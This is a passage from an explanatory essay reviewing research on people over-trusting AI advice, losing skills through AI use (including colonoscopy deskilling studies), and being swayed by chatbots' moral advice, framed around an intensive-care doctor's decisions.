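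Correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when the groups with no money at stake were pooled. The rise in confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale comes from Study 2, which also had no money at stake. People in that study declined to answer less often even without AI, only 17% of the time, perhaps because being asked how confident they were encouraged them to guess.

In Study 3, when no money was at stake, people without AI declined to answer 32 of every 100 questions, got 28 right and got 40 wrong. People with AI declined 2, got 11 right and got 87 wrong. So access to AI added 47 wrong answers, of which about 30 replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a correct answer.

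The marking may exaggerate the loss of correct answers. One question was what vehicle a character called Monica drives. The answer is a blue Toyota Aygo, but the researchers also accepted "a car". Someone who didn't know could score a point with a vague guess, while someone who copied the model's confident "Fiat 500" would be marked wrong. The marking wouldn't affect the number of people who declined to answer.

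Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's behaviour can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone who had found AI reliable on other questions about films might reasonably have trusted it here. When the researchers put the same questions to newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the models were often right about everything except Monica's car. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the advice is usually right, in which case losing them might do no harm.

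The doctor should be worried that people became so confident after just one short statement from a source whose record on such questions they didn't know. "One in twenty" is also a short statement, and it could make her feel certain about the patient without giving her any reason to be more certain.

The doctor may not have to ask for the advice. In Study 4, it appeared automatically beside each question, which is more like her morning list than her chats with the assistant. Without money at stake, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

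### Whether experts resist

The people in these experiments were not experts in their tasks, and specialists might be more likely to notice a bad answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment on 27 radiologists. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions. The radiologists rated breast X-rays on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten X-rays, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

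When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the X-rays correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

We can't conclude that the AI lowered the inexperienced radiologists' performance by 60 points, because the experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones and no group read the X-rays without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, rather than to a product in use.

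Experience also helped in other studies, though by differing amounts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly flagged something, inexperienced doctors called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced doctors called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. This is encouraging, but it may only mean that a few very good doctors can recognise a false alarm.

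Doctors may find it harder to resist an AI's error when the AI misses something, because they then have nothing to examine and reject. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists' median cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that nothing was there. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The AI's answer seems to have changed what these radiologists saw before they had anything to judge.

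Expertise in one's own subject therefore gives some protection, but training in AI did not make physicians immune to AI errors in a trial described by NEJM Clinician. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice did not. We can't tell how much the course helped, because there was no comparison group without it.

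### Planted errors and ordinary ones

Planting errors at random lets researchers show cause and effect. When people do worse on puzzles where the chatbot happened to be wrong, we can't blame the difficulty of the puzzles or the kind of person who uses chatbots. Outside the laboratory, these explanations are much harder to rule out.

These experiments don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose how often it was wrong. Shaw and Nave made the AI wrong about half the time, Marcoccia and colleagues almost always, and Dratsch and colleagues in 12 of the last 40 X-rays. A good hospital assistant should be wrong much less often. A doctor using it would see fewer errors but might be more likely to accept each one, since people tend to check an automated aid less as they come to trust it. The experiments may therefore overestimate how many mistakes AI causes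 and underestimate how likely people are to accept a rare error.

The studies also used particular kinds of error. Shaw and Nave planted the wrong answers that people find most tempting, and few people could check the colour of a cartoon turtle from memory. The doctor, however, can check the date of the scan behind the estimate if she thinks to look. Real errors might be easier to catch because they can be checked, or harder because they are hidden among four hundred pages of notes.

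People in ordinary life can also consult a colleague, search elsewhere or come back to a problem the next day. They use the same assistant for months and may learn its weaknesses. Shaw and Nave note in their preprint that they observed only a single session in a controlled setting, and they suggest moral judgement as a subject for future work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which covers ordinary study of mathematics, interprets a decline in what students retain as large-scale surrender, but infers this from the pattern of results.

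### Making people think first

The simplest remedy is to make accuracy matter more. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, rewards and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers from 20% to 42%. People also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they still followed it most of the time. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. This matters for the doctor, because she already has strong reasons to be right, but nobody tells her whether she was right after she signs a decision to stop treatment.

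Marcoccia and colleagues tested financial incentives without feedback. In Studies 2 to 4, some people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3, every question came with a reminder of these terms. People with access to AI then consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, got 16% right instead of 11%, and declined to answer 8% instead of 2%.

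These improvements are not impressive. People with AI got 16% right and declined 8%, so they must have got 76% wrong, for an average loss of 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents. Anyone could have avoided a loss by writing "I don't know" six times. The researchers expected AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

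Larger stakes might work better, and so might having to justify a decision to someone else. According to RSNA, the radiologists' society, Dratsch thinks making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias. If so, the person who answers for a decision might also judge it better, because she knows the daughter will ask her to explain it. But accountability can't help her check the AI's answer if she lacks the time or means to do so.

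Another remedy is to have people answer before they see the AI's view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates from tissue samples and then saw the AI's. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI. If the doctor had first put the man's chances at one in five and then seen the assistant's one in twenty, the same adjustment would take her to about one in eight. Her first estimate would still count, but whether it should count for half depends on how good each estimate is.

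The more confident people are in their first answer, the less likely they seem to be to switch to an AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found this in an exploratory analysis of 27 people whose first answers differed from the AI's, even after allowing for whether they and the AI were right. Keeping a first answer helps people who have good reason to be confident and harms those who don't.

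An AI's answer can also change how sure people feel, even when they answer first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's. When they changed their rating of the X-ray, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had missed and that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the usual reason was trust in the AI.

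Answering before seeing the AI's answer didn't improve doctors' decisions in the trial by Everett and colleagues either. The case for answering first is stronger when someone needs to know the doctor's independent judgement than when the only aim is to get the most cases right.

Designers can also try to interrupt people's thinking at the moment of decision. Medicine and aviation have long used such interruptions, called cognitive forcing functions, in the form of checklists and diagnostic "time-outs". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. One version showed the AI's suggestion only if people clicked a button, another made them choose before seeing it and then let them revise, and a third made them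 wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image.

Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. People still accepted some bad suggestions on meals where they would have chosen better alone. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of reading it closely. Perhaps a delay works because people have no explanation to impress them while they wait.

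Designs that force people to think also have drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse. Buçinca and colleagues also found that, on average, the designs gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, such people were already less likely to be misled, so forcing designs may give the least help to the people who need it most.

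The participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A hospital that asks its doctors which version of the software they prefer could therefore choose the one that does least to stop them accepting a wrong prognosis.

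## What regular AI use does to human skill

An assistant that is always right could still change the person who uses it. Suppose the hospital's network fails one morning, after the intensive-care doctor has used the assistant for two years. She has no morning list, summary or estimate, and the stroke patient's family is waiting. She might read the paper chart and manage as well as ever, or she might give up after fifty pages and miss the date on the scan.

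Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability through lack of practice, but people use the word for several different losses. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish between knowledge, which is information a person has learned and can recall; skills, which are learned behaviours such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane; and basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, which people need for almost any task. A doctor who uses an AI assistant, for example, may never learn what is in a patient's notes because the assistant summarised them. She may get worse at judging who will recover from a stroke because she has stopped doing it, or her memory and attention may get worse in general. Commentators often present evidence for one of these losses as evidence for all of them.

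A person who uses an AI assistant is also supposed to check it, and for that she needs some ability that doesn't come from the assistant. Her unaided skill would therefore matter even if the assistant were always available. A believer in the extended mind might say it is unfair to test her without the assistant, since nobody would judge Otto's memory by taking away his notebook. That objection is reasonable if the test is only meant to measure how well she works on a normal day.

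### Knowledge that never forms

The loss of knowledge is the easiest to explain, since people tend not to remember material they haven't worked through. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned about a topic using either Google or an AI, then had to advise a friend without help. Those who used the AI spent less time learning and learned less. Their advice was shorter and less distinctive, and raters found it less helpful. The researchers attribute the difference to Google users having to open pages and combine what they found, whereas the AI combined the information for its users.

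In a better-known study, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with a language model, a search engine or no help, while recording their brain activity with scalp electrodes. Margondai and colleagues report that brain connectivity was weaker the more outside help people had. Language model users also felt the least ownership of their essays, and in the first session 83% of them could not accurately quote from what they had just written.

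People have placed more confidence in this study than it deserves. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and each of its three groups had only about 18 people. Kohrs and colleagues published a methodological comment in 2026 documenting problems in the study's analysis and reporting, and Margondai and colleagues treat the study's findings as suggestive at most.

Even if the measurements are right, weaker connectivity while someone is getting help is not a sign of damage, just as leg muscles aren't damaged because they do less work in a lift than on the stairs. The failure to quote is more informative, but it is a failure to acquire knowledge. Someone who pastes in a paragraph has never put its sentences together and has little reason to remember them. Similarly, the doctor might be unable to tell the daughter what her own note says, which would be embarrassing, but she could fix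 that by reading it.

*Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a larger trial with 160 students at a German university. Half will write an essay with GPT-4 and half with a plain text editor, while instruments track their pupils and the blood flow in their brains. The trial should better measure how hard people think while they use AI, but it won't measure what they can do afterwards.

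### Giving up sooner

Measuring what people can do on their own after using an AI assistant requires taking the assistant away. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, running three randomised experiments of about 15 minutes each with 1,222 people in total. The researchers came from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Oxford, MIT and UCLA.

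In the first experiment, people worked through 15 fraction problems, and some of them had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so people could get the correct answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the sidebar solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

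These figures probably exaggerate the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that was easy to pass with GPT-5 in the sidebar. This removed 26% of the people without AI but only 3% of those with it, so the group with AI kept more people who were bad at fractions. The second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone before anyone had AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank to 71% for people who had used AI against 77% for the others. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap. People who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the others.

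The people without AI may have done better because they had just practised on a dozen problems, and many of those with AI had not. This is more plausible than people forgetting how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. Another possible explanation is that the people with AI stopped trying. In all three experiments, the difference in skipping was about half the difference in correct answers, so giving up might explain as much as half of the gap.

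Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds changes how long people think a problem should take, and ordinary effort starts to feel slow. People who never struggle also don't find out what they could have managed alone. Either effect would make them more likely to ask for help next time, so the habit could reinforce itself.

But the experiments made it easy to give up, whereas a doctor can't skip a stroke patient. Participants got the same pay however many problems they solved, and the researchers told them there was no penalty for wrong answers. The researchers also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so we don't know whether the effect would last until the next day, or whether it would grow or fade with daily use.

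Longer trials have mostly involved students. Liu and colleagues cite one by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework later performed worse, and the loss lasted. The best-known trial, by Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues, took place in high-school mathematics classes and is most useful for its findings about design. None of these trials followed people like the doctor, who already had a skill and used AI daily for years.

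### Whether experienced doctors lose their touch

The closest thing to evidence on such people comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the video.

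*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for nearly 28 years on average.

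Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done with the software off, or 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. If AI caused the fall, a few months of part-time help reduced these very experienced doctors' detection rate by about a fifth.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier and later groups, and the groups differed. Patients in the later group were younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, which should lower the detection rate because adenomas are more common in older people. But a larger share were men (45% rather than 38%), which should raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded, and they did not know why more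 than a third of the patients were examined. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that differences between the patients are likely still distorting the result to some extent. She adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find.

The doctors also did more colonoscopies, with the number rising from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that this might explain the fall, through tiredness or haste. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in unmeasured ways.

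The study included only nineteen doctors, and their detection rates fell unevenly. The five women's rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The women therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

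Another objection is weaker than critics have suggested. Neither adenomas per examination nor advanced adenomas showed a statistically significant fall, which Margondai and colleagues call difficult to square with genuine skill loss. But adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about a fifth, as did the share of patients with any adenomas. Those patients had about 1.9 each in both periods, so the two measures reflect the same decline, and adenomas per examination is the noisier one. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a change of nearly half in either direction.

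On days when the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% they had achieved before they ever used it, though this difference could be chance. One possible explanation is that using AI had made the doctors worse at finding adenomas, and the software made up for only part of the decline. Another is that something else, such as the new patients or the heavier workload, lowered detection on all days, and AI helped a little. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Budzyń and colleagues later called their work "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

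*Augmentation or erosion* searched for direct evidence of deskilling in clinical reasoning and found only this study. A later trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

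| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After the AI was removed, neither group performed clearly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

This is less reassuring than it looks. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little chance to become dependent on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did only 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. This group was also still learning, and ordinary improvement over two years could have hidden some harm from AI.

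Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If detection drops only when doctors alternate between working with and without AI, they still have the skill. They may have become less watchful because they were used to the software's help. An earlier laboratory study, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that people's eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI to find polyps. A missed cancer harms the patient whatever the cause, but watchfulness probably returns faster than a forgotten skill does.

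Some limited longer-term evidence comes from a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues. Pedersen and colleagues report that in this study, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, so the study doesn't show how they would have done if they had never used AI.

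### Why general decline is less likely

Cash and colleagues doubt the most frightening possibility, that AI makes people worse at thinking in general, because basic cognitive abilities are hard to change even when people try. For decades, psychologists have given people exercises meant to improve memory and attention, but people get better at the exercises and hardly better at anything else. The improvement seems to come from using existing capacity more efficiently rather than increasing it. If months of deliberate training barely raise working memory, letting a chatbot write emails probably won't lower it much.

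This argument relies on an imperfect analogy. Neglecting an ability may not have the opposite effect of exercising it, and a training course lasts for weeks while AI use may last for decades. Cash and colleagues themselves note that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities. A child who uses AI to avoid schoolwork for twelve years might therefore be at more risk than a doctor who has already trained, though nobody has yet had time to find out.

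Surveys can't settle what regular AI use does to human skill. Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI, according to Margondai and colleagues. The more confident people were in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. Trust may make people think less critically, which would fit the experiments on cognitive surrender. But people may also trust AI more with easy tasks, which need less critical thinking. People may also misremember how much they thought, just as the programmers in METR's trial misjudged how fast they had worked. The survey also did not test what people could do without AI.

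Gerlich (2025) found that people who used AI tools more, especially the youngest, did worse on measures of critical thinking. This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since people who find critical thinking hard have more reason to ask a machine to do it.

A far larger body of evidence on other technology points in the opposite direction. Benge and Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment, as Margondai and colleagues report. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of "digital dementia", but it does not prove that technology protects the brain, since people whose memory is failing may give up on new devices. The same weakness affects the finding that habitual users of satellite navigation have worse spatial memory, which then declines more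 steeply over three years. In that case, the loss is at least in the skill that people handed over to the device.

### Calculators and the argument from composition

People have long worried about new aids to thinking, including writing, which Plato thought would weaken memory. The pocket calculator is the best-studied case. Hembree and Dessart combined 79 classroom studies in 1986, and Ellington combined 54 in 2003. Margondai and colleagues report that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

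Those who think AI will be different usually reply that, unlike a calculator, it also takes over composition. Margondai and colleagues present this as a hypothesis with early and limited support. It is intuitively appealing because a pupil with a calculator still has to decide which numbers to divide and why, whereas a pupil who photographs the page and sends it to a chatbot does not.

The evidence doesn't fit very well with the idea that AI does most harm to skill when it composes and little when it only calculates or spots things. Liu and colleagues found a loss with fractions, which are pure calculation. The software in the Polish centres only draws boxes on a video, so if it did harm the doctors' detection, composition wasn't the cause. Some tools that compose fluently also seem to do no harm. Cash and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that people who treat AI's writing as an example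 to imitate become better writers, even though they put in less effort.

People seem to miss out on practising whichever step the tool performs. This matters if they needed the practice and couldn't get it elsewhere. Calculators came into classrooms where teachers also taught arithmetic by hand and set problems that a calculator couldn't solve alone, which may be why even operational skills did not suffer.

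Writing a draft oneself still matters because it draws on so many skills. Chen and colleagues observe that a calculator replaces one well-defined skill, whereas generative AI spans so many that it is difficult to say which ones it may affect. A language model can take over nearly all the steps that a calculator leaves to the user, including working out what the question is. When a doctor drafts a decision herself, she has to connect her patient's prognosis with what he told his daughter, and she may discover as she writes that they don't fit together. If she only edits drafts, she gets little practice at making that connection, and she sees no sign of this in her daily work.

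### Tutors that withhold the answer

If the trouble lies in which steps the tool performs, changing those steps should change the result. Bastani and colleagues tested this with high-school students learning a new mathematical concept. Some practised without AI, some with a chatbot that would give them full solutions, and some with an AI tutor that checked what they knew and filled the gaps without giving answers. According to Cash and colleagues, students with the answer-giving chatbot did better than the unaided students on the practice questions but worse on a later test without AI. Students with the tutor did no worse on that test than the unaided students.

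This is good evidence that design matters, because both groups used AI and only one was harmed by it. But the tutor seems to have prevented harm without adding any lasting benefit, and Liu and colleagues describe the same result more cautiously, saying the tutor only partly reduced the harm.

The second experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests the same thing. Of the people who had AI, 61% said they mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had worked alone throughout. These groups had started at similar levels, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who ask for hints may also be more likely to keep trying.

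A tutor that withholds answers works only if students can't get them elsewhere, and nearly every student now can. Liu and colleagues call such measures "band-aids" for this reason, and would prefer AI companies to design their products to support what people can do without AI as well as with it. That would help, but the companies face the same commercial pressure to keep AI comfortable to use.

### Practising without the machine

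Unlike a student, the doctor already has the skill, and the hospital can't have her solve every case by hand to preserve it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the title of the Polish study it discusses, argue that some loss is acceptable and call it "skill reallocation". When software reliably spots polyps, doctors may put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about what they find. This becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

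Reallocation is a sensible idea, but van de Sande and colleagues go too far when they say that the Polish study shows it already happening. The study measured a fall in detection and found no improvement in anything else, so reallocation is still unproven.

They recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods of "AI-off practice", either in routine work or in simulation. Measuring both is clearly a good idea, because a hospital that records only the combined result could not see a decline in unaided performance until the network failed. It is less clear that AI-off practice would help. After the software was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations with it off, and their detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, switching it off every few days did not prevent it and may have contributed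 to it.

Aviation has more experience of this than medicine. Airline pilots let automation do most of the flying but regularly use simulators to practise flying by hand and handling failures. Studies disagree about which of their skills fade. Margondai and colleagues report that Casner and colleagues (2014) found automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. The pilots' minds also wandered more. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a later study in which automation had diminished manual skills too.

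If Casner and colleagues are right, a pilot who practises only landing by hand is maintaining the skill that was least at risk. An intensive-care unit could easily make the same mistake. It might switch off its AI assistant every Friday and find that its doctors still type notes and read blood results well, even though they have become worse at noticing when a prognosis depends on an old scan.

A better exercise would use the records of past patients whose treatment continued and whose outcomes the hospital knows. The doctor would read a record without the assistant, estimate the patient's chance of living independently, and then learn what happened. Some records could include an AI estimate with a planted error for her to find. She would get feedback that her real decisions rarely provide, and the unit would learn whether she can still check the assistant. But the records could not show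 whether she had given the right weight to a patient's old remark about nursing homes, so this practice would do little to protect her against moral deskilling.

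## What AI advice and delegation do to moral judgement

Psychologists who study moral judgement have no set of correct answers to compare it with, so most have studied whether AI advice changes what people judge to be right, which is easier to measure.

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) describes an experiment from December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers asked the chatbot, in several wordings, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it, and the researchers kept three of each. Every participant read one of these answers, as a screenshot of a conversation, and then judged one of two versions of the trolley dilemma. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto another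 track, where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

In a follow-up study by the same researchers, 63% of people who read ChatGPT's argument for pushing in the bridge dilemma said that pushing was right, compared with 25% of those who read its argument against (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*). Among participants who read the same answers but believed they came from a "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot therefore did little to reduce its influence.

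They also didn't notice its effect. 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements people said they would have made alone differed according to the advice they had received. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so these judgements should have been about the same in both groups. People estimated that only 67% of the other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

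The experiment had no group that judged the dilemmas without advice, so we can't tell whether the arguments for the sacrifice moved people more than the arguments against it. The researchers also analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this in advance, and it makes sense for studying advice that people took in. But it removed many of those who had skimmed the screenshot, so the effect on ordinary readers was probably smaller.

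The chatbot in the experiment is now outdated. Krügel and colleagues note in the follow-up that later versions recognised the trolley dilemma and took no side, while *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two dilemmas leaned further towards saving the greater number from one version to the next. Models are still inconsistent. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which used everyday quarrels from the website Reddit, found that models' verdicts changed with the way someone presented the quarrel, mostly in borderline cases, which are also the ones where people are most likely to want advice.

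### Whether people weigh the reasons

There is nothing wrong with changing one's mind after hearing a good reason. The assistant might point out that the stroke patient made his remark the week after visiting a dying friend in a particularly grim nursing home. The doctor would then have a reason to give the remark less weight. If she changes her mind only because the assistant recommends it, she has deferred to the assistant, and she can explain the decision to the daughter only by citing the recommendation.

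Krügel and colleagues' follow-up tested which of these was happening in the bridge dilemma. Some of its 1,269 participants read ChatGPT's full answer, including its argument, and others read only the sentence containing the advice. Among those who read the argument, 70% approved of pushing if the advice favoured it and 27% if the advice opposed it. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, so people followed the bare recommendation at least as readily. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant and that any advice offers an easy way out.

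In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas rather than rare ones such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then learns they could get $300 for it online. Participants rated what the seller should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. In the first of three studies, they gave more selfish answers after selfish advice than after altruistic advice, whether they believed the advice came from GPT-4o or from a philosopher with a PhD.

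In the second study, 490 people first tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI. The researchers had instructed it to be useless for half of them. When one participant asked what to do about lazy teammates, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions. People rated this version far less trustworthy, but when it later gave sensible-sounding advice about one of the dilemmas, the advice influenced them about as much as the same advice from the good version.

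The third study varied the reasons given for recommending the selfish option. When the recommendation came with only a restatement of the dilemma, people's answers moved about 7 points toward the selfish option. Good reasons did not make a statistically significant difference. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and resent a low price, moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if nothing looks wrong.

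That conclusion may be slightly too harsh. People who saw good reasons and people who saw none moved by 8.4 points on average, so those who saw good reasons must have moved by about 10. The study may have been too small to confirm a difference of that size. The reasons are also obvious in the laptop and trolley cases, since selling the laptop online is worth a hundred dollars and five lives are more than one. A recommendation without reasons could prompt people to think again and supply these reasons themselves, which isn't quite deference. Reasons might matter more in the intensive-care unit, where the decisive one could be hundreds of pages into the notes.

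Arguments can accompany large changes of mind. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people judged the switch and bridge versions of the trolley dilemma, then read an AI's case against their judgement. About 32% reversed their judgement of the switch dilemma and 37% reversed their judgement of the bridge dilemma.

All of these experiments measured one-off changes. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, raises the possibility that people who receive advice about many dilemmas eventually absorb the adviser's moral outlook. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested something close to this. They built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another from consequences. The 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone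 again two weeks after that.

The people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot became more inclined to follow rules, and the others became more inclined to go by consequences. Immediately after the conversations, the groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations for rules and nearly 1 for consequences. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.5 and 0.7, still large for a single session. Each chatbot strengthened only the inclination it argued for, so familiarity with the test can't explain the result.

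Lyu and colleagues think the persistence suggests "deep internalization", but people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. Some may have remembered their earlier conclusions without changing how they would approach a new dilemma. Lyu and colleagues' second experiment gives the internalization interpretation a little support, because the shifts carried over to people's views on social and political policies.

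If the effect is real, it is a problem for the idea that humans supply the standards and AI applies them. Suppose the maker of the doctor's assistant had trained it to favour outcomes over promises. After two years of discussing cases with it, the doctor might review its drafts by standards she had partly picked up from it. She would approve more of them, and everyone could take this as a sign that the drafts were getting better.

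### What it means that people like the advice

People seem to think AI gives rather good moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 American adults compared ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why some act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair and a university student the other. Without knowing this, participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair, rational and trustworthy, but not more compassionate, and thought their author more virtuous. The preference was moderate. When asked which passage they agreed with, they chose GPT-4's in about two more of the ten pairs than the student's.

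The students were beginners in philosophy, although the researchers had chosen the best passages from a class of 68. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They judged GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

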